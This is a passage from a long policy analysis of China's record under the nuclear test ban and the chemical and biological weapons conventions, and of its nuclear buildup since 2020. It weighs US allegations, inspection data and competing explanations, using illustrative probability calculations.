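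The American figures are compatible with each other. A September 2026 report gave the yield as 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Liang cites a 2012 estimate by the US National Academies of Sciences that decoupling in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If 10 tons was the apparent yield, the real yield was 200 to 400 tons, in the range DiNanno mentioned. If 10 tons was the real yield, a decoupled explosion would have looked like a quarter to half a ton. Officials have not publicly explained whether they mean the apparent or the real yield, and the arithmetic shows only that a hidden test was possible.

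China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. The United States does have a motive to make it. Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that the country would resume tests "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired the day before his speech. The accusation could still be true, and American intelligence agencies may hold unpublished evidence. Based on the public evidence, the test is possible but unproven.

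### What a secret test would show

If the United States is right, China broke the norm against nuclear testing when it thought nobody could tell, as the Soviet Union did with the norm against biological weapons. DiNanno said China hid the tests because it knew they violated its commitments, which would mean that it recognised the norm but had not internalised it.

A confirmed secret test would rule out an internalized norm among the people who ran the site, but it would do little to decide between the other two explanations. Johnston's explanation of the signature would still hold, because social influence works only on behavior that others can see. The instrumental explanation would also fit, because detection would be unlikely and penalties nearly absent.

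The size of the explosion would also matter. The National Academies judged that tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could improve designs for compact warheads. China would learn much less from a test that barely passed the point of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Even the larger tests would not replace the full-scale explosions that China gave up in 1996, so a proven violation would show that China had kept part of a promise that limited its weapons program and cheated on the rest.

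The treaty would let inspectors visit the site to resolve such disputes, but only once it enters into force. China fought in 1996 for the rule that is preventing that. Sha has defended the rule's list of 44 states as a technical one, taken from IAEA data and accepted by all the negotiators. Whatever the motive, the rule has left both China and its critics without an inspection that could show who is right.

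### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed the allegations quietly in 2026, on the sidelines of international meetings. Neither government has published what they said. CNN reported on 6 October that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites and that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that China had proposed any such visits.

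The five recognised nuclear powers also met in New York that week. In May, Britain, France and the United States had proposed that the five discuss ways to improve the monitoring of tests of any yield. The United States has also been working on detection on its own. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). But on 8 October the American delegation held a public event at the UN where Yeaw repeated the charge. In announcing the event, the US mission called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomats found Yeaw's presentation confrontational.

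On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for doing so, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A visit to Lop Nur would now be less conclusive than one in 2020, because the radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within weeks or months. Inspectors could still examine the tunnels and look for a cavity large enough to muffle an explosion. An inspection would be far harder to fake than a denial, and China has not publicly offered one.

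## Has China carried out the chemical and biological weapons conventions?

Unlike the test ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force, and OPCW inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspections. If China keeps its promises only when others would catch it breaking them, it should comply less with the biological treaty.

### Declarations and laws

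China signed the chemical convention on the day it opened for signature, 13 January 1993, and its legislature approved ratification in 1996. The government deposited the ratification on 25 April 1997, four days before the convention took effect. The United States ratified on the same day, so China may have been waiting for it to act, as it still seems to be doing with the nuclear test ban. China also had a commercial reason to join, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members and China was building what is now the world's largest chemical industry.

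Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, China declared in 1997 that it had dismantled a small offensive programme. The admission was awkward because the government presents China as a victim of chemical weapons.

China began to legislate before the Chemical Weapons Convention bound it. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, a list of those chemicals in 1996 and detailed rules in 1997, and has since amended all three, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A committee of 17 government bodies coordinates the work, and an office in the industry ministry handles daily operations. Provinces have their own agencies, as do some cities and counties with large chemical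 industries. Like the IMF members that von Stein studied, China did much of its adjusting early, but it would have had little need for a list of controlled chemicals if it had not planned to join.

Legislation on biological weapons came much later. The earliest law cited in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) is a criminal law amendment passed in December 2001, 17 years after China joined. It punishes people who illegally make, store or release pathogens or toxic substances, and was mainly meant to combat terrorism. Export regulations followed in 2002. The biosecurity law that expressly forbids developing biological weapons took effect in April 2021. The delay suggests that a treaty with inspectors gave officials a more urgent reason to act, because they had to produce accurate declarations every year. It doesn't show that China broke the biological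 weapons convention, since a government might not need a law to restrain its own army.

### What the inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from nerve agents and others with hardly any civilian use to bulk industrial products such as phosgene. Members declare the plants that handle significant amounts of these chemicals, as well as large plants making other organic chemicals. Inspectors visit a selection of these plants, compare equipment and records with the declaration, and look for listed chemicals that should not be there.

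China declared 1,450 sites for 2022, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation* (2023). Of these, 1,390 were large enough to inspect, about 28 per cent of the world total. The OPCW had carried out 621 inspections in China by April 2023 and 710 by March 2025. The ministry says every inspection confirmed China's compliance. The OPCW does not publish its reports on individual plants, but Meier and Staack describe China as a party "in good standing" that declared and dismantled its old programme as the rules required.

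The inspection totals make the checking look more intensive than it is. Of the 621 inspections, 475 were at industrial sites and the other 146 concerned weapons that Japan had abandoned in China. The Arms Control Association writes that over 500 inspections have verified the end of China's old programme, but on China's own figures nearly all of them must have examined something else.

Inspectors carried out 84 industrial inspections in China between January 2018 and April 2023, or about 16 a year. At that pace, they would need almost 90 years to visit every eligible Chinese site once. The pandemic reduced the number of visits, and inspectors go more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals, so a factory making nerve agent ingredients is much more likely to be inspected than the average suggests. China has asked the OPCW to spread inspections in a geographically balanced way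 and to avoid adding to the burden on industry. If that means an even spread across regions, China's share of inspections would be smaller than its share of the world's plants.

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, and the United States says it prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases. So the chance of detecting a violation is fairly high at a declared plant but unknown at a secret one.

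China accepts inspections of itself but has opposed letting the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. In June 2018, after repeated chemical attacks in Syria, it and 23 other states voted against giving the organisation this task. It then voted against the OPCW's budget for five years running because the budget paid for the investigators. The ministry argues that the convention does not provide for such a team and that its findings could not be impartial. This might be a sincere legal view, but it also spared Russia and Syria embarrassment.

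### Japan's abandoned weapons

China benefits from the convention in a way few other members do, because it obliges a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to pay for their destruction. Japanese forces buried or abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, and these have since turned up at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and other regions. According to the ministry, the two governments' joint operations had destroyed 65,903 of the munitions by the end of March 2023. Japan had by then missed four deadlines, and the OPCW's executive council had approved a new plan in October 2022.

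China uses the Chemical Weapons Convention to press Japan to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. China put these weapons first in its statement to the OPCW's thirtieth annual conference. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, also begins its list of unresolved chemical weapons problems with abandoned and old munitions. A year later, China was still urging Japan to speed up the destruction, which it called a legal obligation, according to CGTN's *China urges Japan to fulfill obligations on abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

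If China broke the convention, it would weaken its own claim against Japan. This raises B in the instrumental reading's rule, the benefit China gets from another party's compliance. Nearly a quarter of the inspections on Chinese soil up to 2023 checked work that Japan owed China. Self-interest explains much of China's compliance with this treaty, so that compliance is weak evidence that China has internalized the norm.

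### The Yinhe

China's most famous experience of chemical inspection came before the OPCW existed. In July 1993, the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China denied it. Under American pressure, ports in the Gulf turned the ship away, and it waited at sea for about three weeks. China then agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, led by Saudi inspectors with American experts advising. The inspectors opened the containers and found none of the alleged ingredients, and the search ended in early September. The United States declined to apologise and said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

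Sha Zukang led the Chinese side in Dammam. The inspection cleared China, which is an argument for having inspectors. But the ship had been stranded for weeks because of faulty intelligence, and China had no court or organisation where it could seek redress. That experience may help explain why Chinese negotiators worried so much about abuse of on-site inspections in the test ban talks that began a few months later.

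In May 1997, less than a month after the convention took effect, Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. American officials said they had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. Although the *Yinhe* case is a reason to check American accusations, the sanctions show that China's export controls had gaps.

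### American doubts about chemical research

In 2003, the United States alleged that China had an "advanced chemical weapons research and development program". The Arms Control Association notes that U.S. claims have since become milder. In its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), the U.S. State Department wrote that it "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations, a finding it first made in 2021. It made the firmer finding of non-compliance only for Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria.

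The department is concerned about research with possible military uses. It says that scientists at a Chinese military institute have expressed interest in the military applications of drugs such as fentanyl, which can knock out or kill people when sprayed as an aerosol. Other Chinese organisations have studied animal venoms and marine toxins for the military. The department did not allege that China stockpiles or produces chemical weapons.

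When American diplomats raised the matter in November 2023, Chinese officials repeated that China does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. But China issued a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria saying that the convention lets each government choose its own method of law enforcement, including toxic chemicals in suitable types and quantities. It had also opposed a 2021 decision by the convention's members that using such drugs as aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement. China may have been defending its partners or its sovereignty, but if it has no interest in these aerosols, accepting the decision would have been an easy way to reassure others. Bonnie Jenkins, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, raised China's work on such drugs and toxins again at the OPCW's conference in November 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025).

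Routine inspections are poorly suited to settling this dispute. The chemical weapons convention lets each member keep one small facility that makes tiny amounts of the most toxic chemicals, mainly to test protective equipment. China's is at a military institute of chemical defence, and OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019. But an inspector who finds a few grams of a toxin cannot easily tell whether the laboratory is developing an antidote or a weapon. Both conventions define a banned weapon largely by its purpose, so evidence of intent matters more than possession.

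### What the biological returns leave out

In 1987, members of the biological convention began exchanging annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, defensive research, publications and laws. The Chinese and U.S. governments now both say that China has submitted one every year since 1989, although the Chinese ministry has elsewhere given 1988 as the first year. China's record is better than that of most members. Just over 110 of the 186 submitted a report in 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025).

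Filing a return under the Biological Weapons Convention is a political commitment, and nobody checks the contents. Since 1991, states have also been expected to declare any past offensive and defensive programmes going back to 1946. China has never declared an offensive programme. The US State Department assesses that it had one from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, before 1972. China reportedly weaponized ricin, botulinum toxins and the agents of anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia. Its returns have never mentioned the two sites, and they omit its research on marine toxins.

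If the department's dates are right, the programme continued for several years after China promised to end it. This would be a serious breach, of the kind the instrumental reading predicts when nobody can check. But the department has published little of the evidence, and the same passage contains an error. It refers to China signing the treaty in 1972, but China never signed it. China became a party in 1984, as the passage also states.

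The department is more cautious in its formal findings. It wrote in April 2025 that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW [biological weapons] applications" and that these activities raise concerns about compliance with the treaty's basic ban. It also said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated its old programme, as the treaty requires.

| | Chemical convention (State Department, 2024) | Biological convention (State Department, 2025) |
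|---|---|---|
| Recent research | "Cannot certify" that China has met its obligations, because of work on drugs and toxins | Toxin research "raises concerns" about compliance |
| Past programme | No new allegation | An offensive programme existed until at least the late 1980s; too little information to tell whether China eliminated it |
| Firmer finding against other states | Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria are in non-compliance | North Korea and Russia are in violation |
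| China's position | It does not use fentanyl for law enforcement | It has always carried out all its obligations |

The department also judged that China is "probably" capable of using publicly available AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons. That judgement does not cover whether China has tried.

China has responded partly with accusations of its own. In October 2021, Beijing and Moscow jointly claimed that American "overseas military biological activities" raised serious doubts about compliance with the treaty. China has also backed Russia's claims, which Meier and Staack call baseless, that Western-funded laboratories in Ukraine do weapons work. It has been less willing to answer questions about its own activities. In 2020, Chinese officials missed an online meeting with American officials about biological compliance, citing technical problems, according to The Washington Times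 (2021). The Washington Times (2022) reported that this was their first refusal in four years and that they declined again in 2021.

Most outside assessments are kinder to China than Washington's. *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation*, a book covering 1985 to 2001, concludes that China did not always meet American expectations but performed acceptably by international standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the American report as a whole for offering little evidence. Neither settles whether sites in Beijing and Lingbao once produced biological weapons, which only documents, witnesses or a visit could establish.

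### China and the missing inspectorate

In 1995, members of the biological treaty began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. China took part but was wary of intrusive inspections. Like several developing countries, it also wanted the protocol to curb the export controls that Western governments applied to biological equipment. The negotiations collapsed after the United States, in July 2001, rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. The United States argued that the measures would not catch cheats and would expose American defence and commercial secrets.

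China now says it regrets the failure. At the 2022 review conference it proposed a verification mechanism, and it later submitted a working paper calling such a mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance. The conference set up a working group to consider measures to strengthen the treaty, including legally binding ones, and the group met from 2023 to 2025. China wants the group's work to lead to new negotiations. But in November 2026 the treaty still had no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

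Since 2001, China has had to do little to support a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, because it could expect the United States to block one. Its support earns it credit with the many developing countries that want a protocol, and it has not had to open its laboratories to inspectors. Its position on the test ban is similar. Meier and Staack observe that China generally prefers binding agreements between governments with the least invasive verification possible. China could therefore demand a binding protocol and still want a weak one.

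China's support for a verification protocol to the biological convention could also be sincere. By its ministry's count, China has accepted more industrial inspections under the chemical convention than any other country, so it has shown that it can accept foreign inspectors. Gill and Medeiros thought China would be more open about its military where such openness was common internationally, though only within conservative limits. A protocol that applied to everyone would meet that condition. China's position could soon face a better test. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological convention with an AI verification system. If Washington makes a serious proposal, Beijing will have to accept inspections or explain why it no longer wants them.

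### Comparing the two records

China's conduct appears to differ between the two treaties. Under the chemical weapons convention, it declared its old programme, legislated early and accepts foreign inspectors. Under the biological weapons convention, it legislated late, has avoided some compliance talks and has not declared the programme that Washington alleges. The instrumental reading predicts this pattern.

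But China also had different incentives to declare past chemical and biological programmes. The chemical convention had only just taken effect in 1997, so China could declare a past chemical programme without admitting a breach. China had belonged to the biological convention since 1984, so declaring a biological programme that lasted beyond that year would have meant admitting a violation. A government could respect the ban today and still conceal what an earlier leadership did. There may also have been no biological programme to declare.

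The comparison is harder still because the chance of discovering a breach differs so much. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a hidden chemical weapons programme, and the same chance for a biological one. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would find the chemical programme half the time, and would find the biological one only 5 per cent of the time. If they find neither, the analyst should lower the chance of a chemical programme to 11 per cent:

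0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.11

The chance of a biological programme falls only from 20 to 19 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) = 0.19. These figures are invented, but they show that two equally clean records can justify different degrees of confidence.

Inspections can also deter the violations they are meant to detect, so a clean chemical record could mean that China was deterred, that it never wanted the weapons, or that it hid them well. Little deters cheating under the biological treaty, so a clean record there would be better evidence that China had internalized the norm, if anyone could establish such a record.

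Inspections can also make a well-policed treaty look worse, because they uncover more breaches. Inspectors find late declarations and missing records at chemical plants, while nobody looks for similar faults in biological laboratories. But inspections can also clear a government of suspicion. The search at Dammam ended the *Yinhe* affair within days, whereas American doubts about China's biological work have lasted since the State Department first reported them in 1993.

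The two treaties also require China to give up different things, so even a proven difference in compliance would not show that inspections caused it. Chemical weapons are of limited use to a state with nuclear missiles, and the chemical convention gives China access to trade in chemicals and a claim on Japan over the chemical weapons it abandoned there. Biological research is harder to give up because the same laboratories work on vaccines and biological defence. A limit on AI development would raise a similar difficulty if the same computers were used for permitted and forbidden work.

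China could answer some of these doubts without a protocol. In 2013, France invited foreign experts to examine a biological laboratory as a trial of voluntary peer review, and several other governments have since held similar visits. If Beijing opened the two sites that Washington names, along with their records, it would be accepting a check that no treaty requires. A refusal would be weaker evidence, since a government with nothing to hide might, after the *Yinhe*, see little reason to accept an inspection based on another American accusation.

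## Does the nuclear buildup since 2020 refute the socialization reading?

Since 2020 China has roughly doubled its nuclear arsenal, which no treaty limits, and turned down every American proposal to negotiate a ceiling. Sceptics can take this as a sign that forty years of disarmament meetings changed little that matters. Defenders of the socialization reading can answer that China never accepted a norm against building more weapons, so the buildup doesn't show that it abandoned one.

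### How much has China built?

China does not publish the size of its arsenal. The usual public estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which gives a figure for each January, and from the US Defense Department's annual report to Congress on the Chinese military.

| Year | SIPRI, warheads in January | Defense Department, in that year's report |
|---|---|---|
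| 2020 | 320 | Low 200s |
| 2021 | 350 | No current figure |
| 2022 | 350 | More than 400 |
| 2023 | 410 | More than 500 |
| 2024 | 500 | More than 600 |
| 2025 | 600 | Low 600s |
| 2026 | 620 | – |

Part of the rise may reflect better counting, since *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) presents its SIPRI figures as replacing all earlier ones. But the stockpile also grew faster than Washington expected. As late as June 2021, *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) cited a Defense Department view that it might double within a decade, but by the department's own count it tripled in four years.

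Growth slowed in 2025, when SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 warheads. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding almost 100 a year, as China did in 2023 and 2024.

China has also changed how it would deliver the warheads. In 2020 it deployed a nuclear-capable bomber and a new mobile missile, the DF-41. It added a longer-range submarine missile in 2022 and a silo-based version of its DF-31 missile in 2023. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) describes two reported tests in the summer of 2021 of a system that puts a warhead into low orbit for part of its flight, which shortens the warning an enemy gets. Commercial satellite images also revealed three new missile fields with a total of 320 silos.

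The Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 of the silos. SIPRI later estimated the number at "hundreds" by January 2026, with another 30 silos nearing completion in the mountains of eastern China, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

| January 2026 (SIPRI estimates) | China | United States | Russia |
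|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 620 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| All warheads, including retired ones | 620 | 5,042 | 5,420 |
| Warheads on missiles or at operational bases | About 34 | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 475 | 400 | 324 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 72 | 280 | 208 |
| Nuclear bombers | 20 | 65 | 60 |

China now has more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States or Russia, but only about a sixth as many stockpiled warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia. Kristensen and Korda assign 150 warheads to the 320 new silos. They think China keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage, as it has for decades. They estimate that 34 warheads are with operational forces, but they call this figure very uncertain, and it rests partly on private remarks by American officials.

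### From the first refusal to Shenzhen

In 2019 Donald Trump proposed that China join the United States and Russia in negotiating nuclear limits, and Beijing refused. Its answer has hardly changed since. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later called the request "unreasonable and unrealistic" (quoted in French in La Nouvelle Tribune, *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale*, 2026). In 2020 Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, tried to pressure Beijing by saying the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Hiim and Trøan report that many Chinese analysts concluded Washington wanted someone to blame for the likely end of New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range weapons.

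China was more willing to sign general statements. In January 2022, while it was building its silo fields, it joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring that nobody can win a nuclear war. The five also reaffirmed their disarmament duties under the NPT and said they meant to avoid an arms race that "would benefit no one", according to the Spanish text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*.

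Chinese and American officials held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. The Americans pressed for more openness and measures to reduce the risk of war, but made little progress. In 2024 China suspended the talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China acknowledged an interest in reducing nuclear risks, but proposed doing so through a promise by all five recognized nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first. Critics consider such a promise unenforceable, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR.

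New START expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides worked out a replacement, but Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor.

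On 15 October Trump told Newsmax that the United States was talking to Russia and China about denuclearisation. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应无核化* (2026) reports that the next day Mao Ning, a Chinese spokeswoman, called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage. The same day at the UN, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called on the state with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

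Five weeks later Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for an 80-minute meeting. Only the last of the four points in their declaration concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and pledged to "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the full text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

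The declaration contains no date or agenda for the dialogue, no limit on weapons and no promise to negotiate one. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised to keep coordinating at working level (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). But a Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, said later that the three governments had not yet scheduled any consultations on nuclear risks (Life.ru's *Ушаков*). The declaration also leaves out Xi's suggestion of channels for communication in a crisis.

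According to an analysis in Responsible Statecraft, summarised in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين*, the dialogue between China, the United States and Russia is significant because China had not previously agreed to three-way talks on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association is less impressed, because the five recognised nuclear powers have held a dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results, and their 2022 statement went further than the new pledge by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. The format is new, but China has promised no more than it had already promised elsewhere.

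The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat the demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. He may have left it out to be a polite host, since his diplomats had repeated it a month earlier. That morning Trump told Fox News how the Chinese answered when he asked them to stop building: "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" If he quoted them accurately, China has specified the cut it wants in return. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still almost three times as many as China has.

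### China's theory of arms control

American negotiators usually want to know how many weapons the other side has, where they are and how to verify this. Chinese officials put more weight on what the other side intends to do with them. Gallagher argues that both approaches are internally consistent.

The Chinese argument starts from the claim that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail. A state that will only retaliate needs a force that can survive an attack and hit back, but that force doesn't have to match its enemy's. A small force survives partly because the enemy can't find all of it, so publishing numbers and locations would make it easier to destroy. Reassurance therefore has to come from declared intentions, such as a promise never to strike first, and from conduct that fits them, such as keeping warheads in storage. On this view, states with far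 more weapons than they need for retaliation should cut first.

The two sides also disagree about the order of negotiations. American officials expect trust to grow out of small practical agreements, while Chinese officials want to settle general principles before working out practical measures. China's agreements with Russia fit the order China prefers. In 1994 China and Russia promised not to aim nuclear weapons at each other or use them first against each other.

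Washington doubts no-first-use promises because a government can break them in minutes. The Soviet Union gave it good reason to doubt them when it made such a promise in 1982 but did not change its war plans or training to match.

Wu (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds in *Keeping Pace with the Times* that China's arms control tradition aims to protect military modernisation, puts building weapons ahead of reassuring others, and depends on secrecy. He traces it to China's weakness when it faced American nuclear threats in the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet one in 1969. The dispute over the 1963 test ban also convinced China that arms control was a way to hold it back.

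If Wu is right, the theory is partly a justification for building weapons. China's "deep cuts first" condition supports him. China originally asked the superpowers to cut their arsenals by half, but in the 1980s it changed "half" to "drastic". Each superpower had more than 20,000 warheads in 1982 and has since cut far more than half, but nobody can show that a cut is drastic enough if China never gives a figure. But the original offer also required the superpowers to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and they never stopped improving them. The United States finished the first of a new type of nuclear bomb in 2025, so China can say that its terms remain unmet.

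### Has China breached Article VI?

Article VI of the NPT obliges each party "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and to achieve nuclear disarmament. It sets no ceiling on warheads, so China does not break it merely by building more. China's refusal to negotiate is harder to defend, because the article makes no exception for states with smaller arsenals.

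China can reply that it takes part in the five-power dialogue and the Conference on Disarmament, and that it has proposed a treaty on no first use. But that proposal concerns how states use nuclear weapons, and the article is about ending the race to build them. China can also point out that the United States turned down Putin's offer in 2026 and is not negotiating with anyone. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, and by that standard all five recognised nuclear powers have a poor record.

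No court has ruled on whether any of them is in breach. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. China and five others did not accept the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan without deciding whether they had met their obligations. China's conduct is hard to reconcile with the article's purpose, but so is the conduct of the states accusing it.

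### Why build now?

Chinese strategists usually say they fear for their ability to retaliate. They have long regarded American missile defence as the main threat to it, because it might stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. They also worry about accurate conventional weapons that could destroy missiles on the ground. The number of warheads that would get through is roughly

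warheads able to reach the enemy × share that survive the first strike × share that get past the defences

Suppose China has 100 such warheads, a fifth would survive an American first strike, and half of those would get through American defences, so ten would land. If better American sensors and missiles halved the share that survive, and better defences halved the share that get through, only 2.5 would land. China would then need 400 warheads to restore the same deterrent. These numbers are invented, but they show how a government could quadruple its arsenal without changing its goals.

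The silos fit this explanation. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would use 640, more than a third of what the United States has deployed, even if many of the silos were empty. Gallagher wrote in 2019 that China had "not (yet)" undertaken a major buildup, partly because its experts were confident that the United States could not neutralise their forces. They may have since lost that confidence. Wu reports that China's nuclear establishment is still worried after the expansion, partly because of Trump's planned "Golden Dome" missile defence.

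The timing of the buildup is harder to explain. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and China's arsenal grew slowly for the next 18 years. Hiim and Trøan write that Chinese views hardened after the American nuclear and missile defence reviews of 2018 and 2019, which would put the cause closer in time to the buildup. But missile fields of this size take years to plan, and China may have decided to build them before either review.

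China may also be expanding its arsenal for status. It showed several new nuclear systems in public for the first time at its September 2025 parade. In Gallagher's account, Chinese leaders also build advanced weapons partly to win a seat when governments discuss how to use them. But China does not disclose the size of its arsenal, and a state that wanted admiration for that size probably would. For decades, China also claimed prestige for having a small arsenal and presented itself as the most responsible of the major nuclear powers.

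Most of the growth happened under Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012. He made the missile force a full branch of the military at the end of 2015, and in 2022 told the Communist Party congress that China would build a strong system of strategic deterrence. With that ambition and more personal power than his predecessors, he could plausibly have overruled diplomats who worried about appearances, but no published record shows who decided on the buildup or what arguments they heard.

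The most worrying explanation for the buildup is that China wants an advantage in a war over Taiwan. Even with fewer warheads than the United States, it could have enough, of enough kinds, to make an American president hesitate to use or threaten nuclear weapons while China fought with conventional ones. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can reach American bases in the western Pacific with nuclear or conventional warheads, and SIPRI thinks a third of the launchers have a nuclear role. American officials also believe China is learning to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, using satellites that can detect an enemy launch within 90 seconds.

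The same equipment would help a state that only wanted to retaliate, so satellite images alone cannot show whether China is acting from fear or ambition. A change in doctrine, such as dropping the no-first-use promise that China repeated in November 2025, would be better evidence of ambition. Proof of the small test explosions that Washington alleges would also suggest ambition, because such tests could help China design low-yield battlefield weapons.

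| Explanation | Consequence for the instrumental reading | Consequence for the socialization reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fear for the retaliatory force | Fits well: a ceiling became more burdensome as the threat grew | Can survive, if officials still hold other norms but judged the danger too great |
| Status | Fits if prestige brings China something useful | Fits if China wants the respect of powers that admire large arsenals, rather than of states that want disarmament |
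| Xi's politics | Fits poorly if one leader's preferences overrode China's interests | Fits: the socialized diplomats lost the argument |
| Advantage over Taiwan | Fits best | Does the most damage, because it suggests that China's aims never changed |

### Was there a norm to break?

The best defence of the socialization reading is that diplomats can only absorb the norms that institutions teach, and none of the treaties and meetings that Johnston studied capped China's arsenal. The Conference on Disarmament never agreed a limit on the number of warheads, and the only such limits applied to Washington and Moscow. Britain and France, the other recognised nuclear powers, don't behave as if there were a norm against building up. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021 and stopped publishing its numbers. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal and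 no longer disclose its size.

Still, China helped to create a norm against nuclear buildups, if not a treaty limit. From 1964 onwards, China denounced the superpowers for building up, and in 2022 it signed a statement against arms races. It says it keeps its own forces at the minimum that its security requires, which it would not need to say if it saw nothing wrong with a buildup. China recognises the norm, but either does not believe in it or defines the minimum so loosely that it rules out almost nothing.

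The defence also limits what the socialization reading can explain. The forums China joined in 1980 dealt mainly with arms races. If Chinese officials learned nothing there in four decades about the size of their own arsenal, socialization can change a state's conduct only where a specific agreement already exists, and it is little help in predicting whether China will accept a deeper one.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the buildup should count. Suppose that a buildup like this had a probability of 0.8 on the instrumental reading and, because no treaty forbade it, a probability as high as 0.5 on the socialization reading. The likelihood ratio is then 0.625, and an analyst who began with even odds would move to 38 per cent for the socialization reading. An analyst who accepts the defence completely would give the buildup the same probability on both readings and not move, so in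 neither case does the buildup refute the socialization reading.

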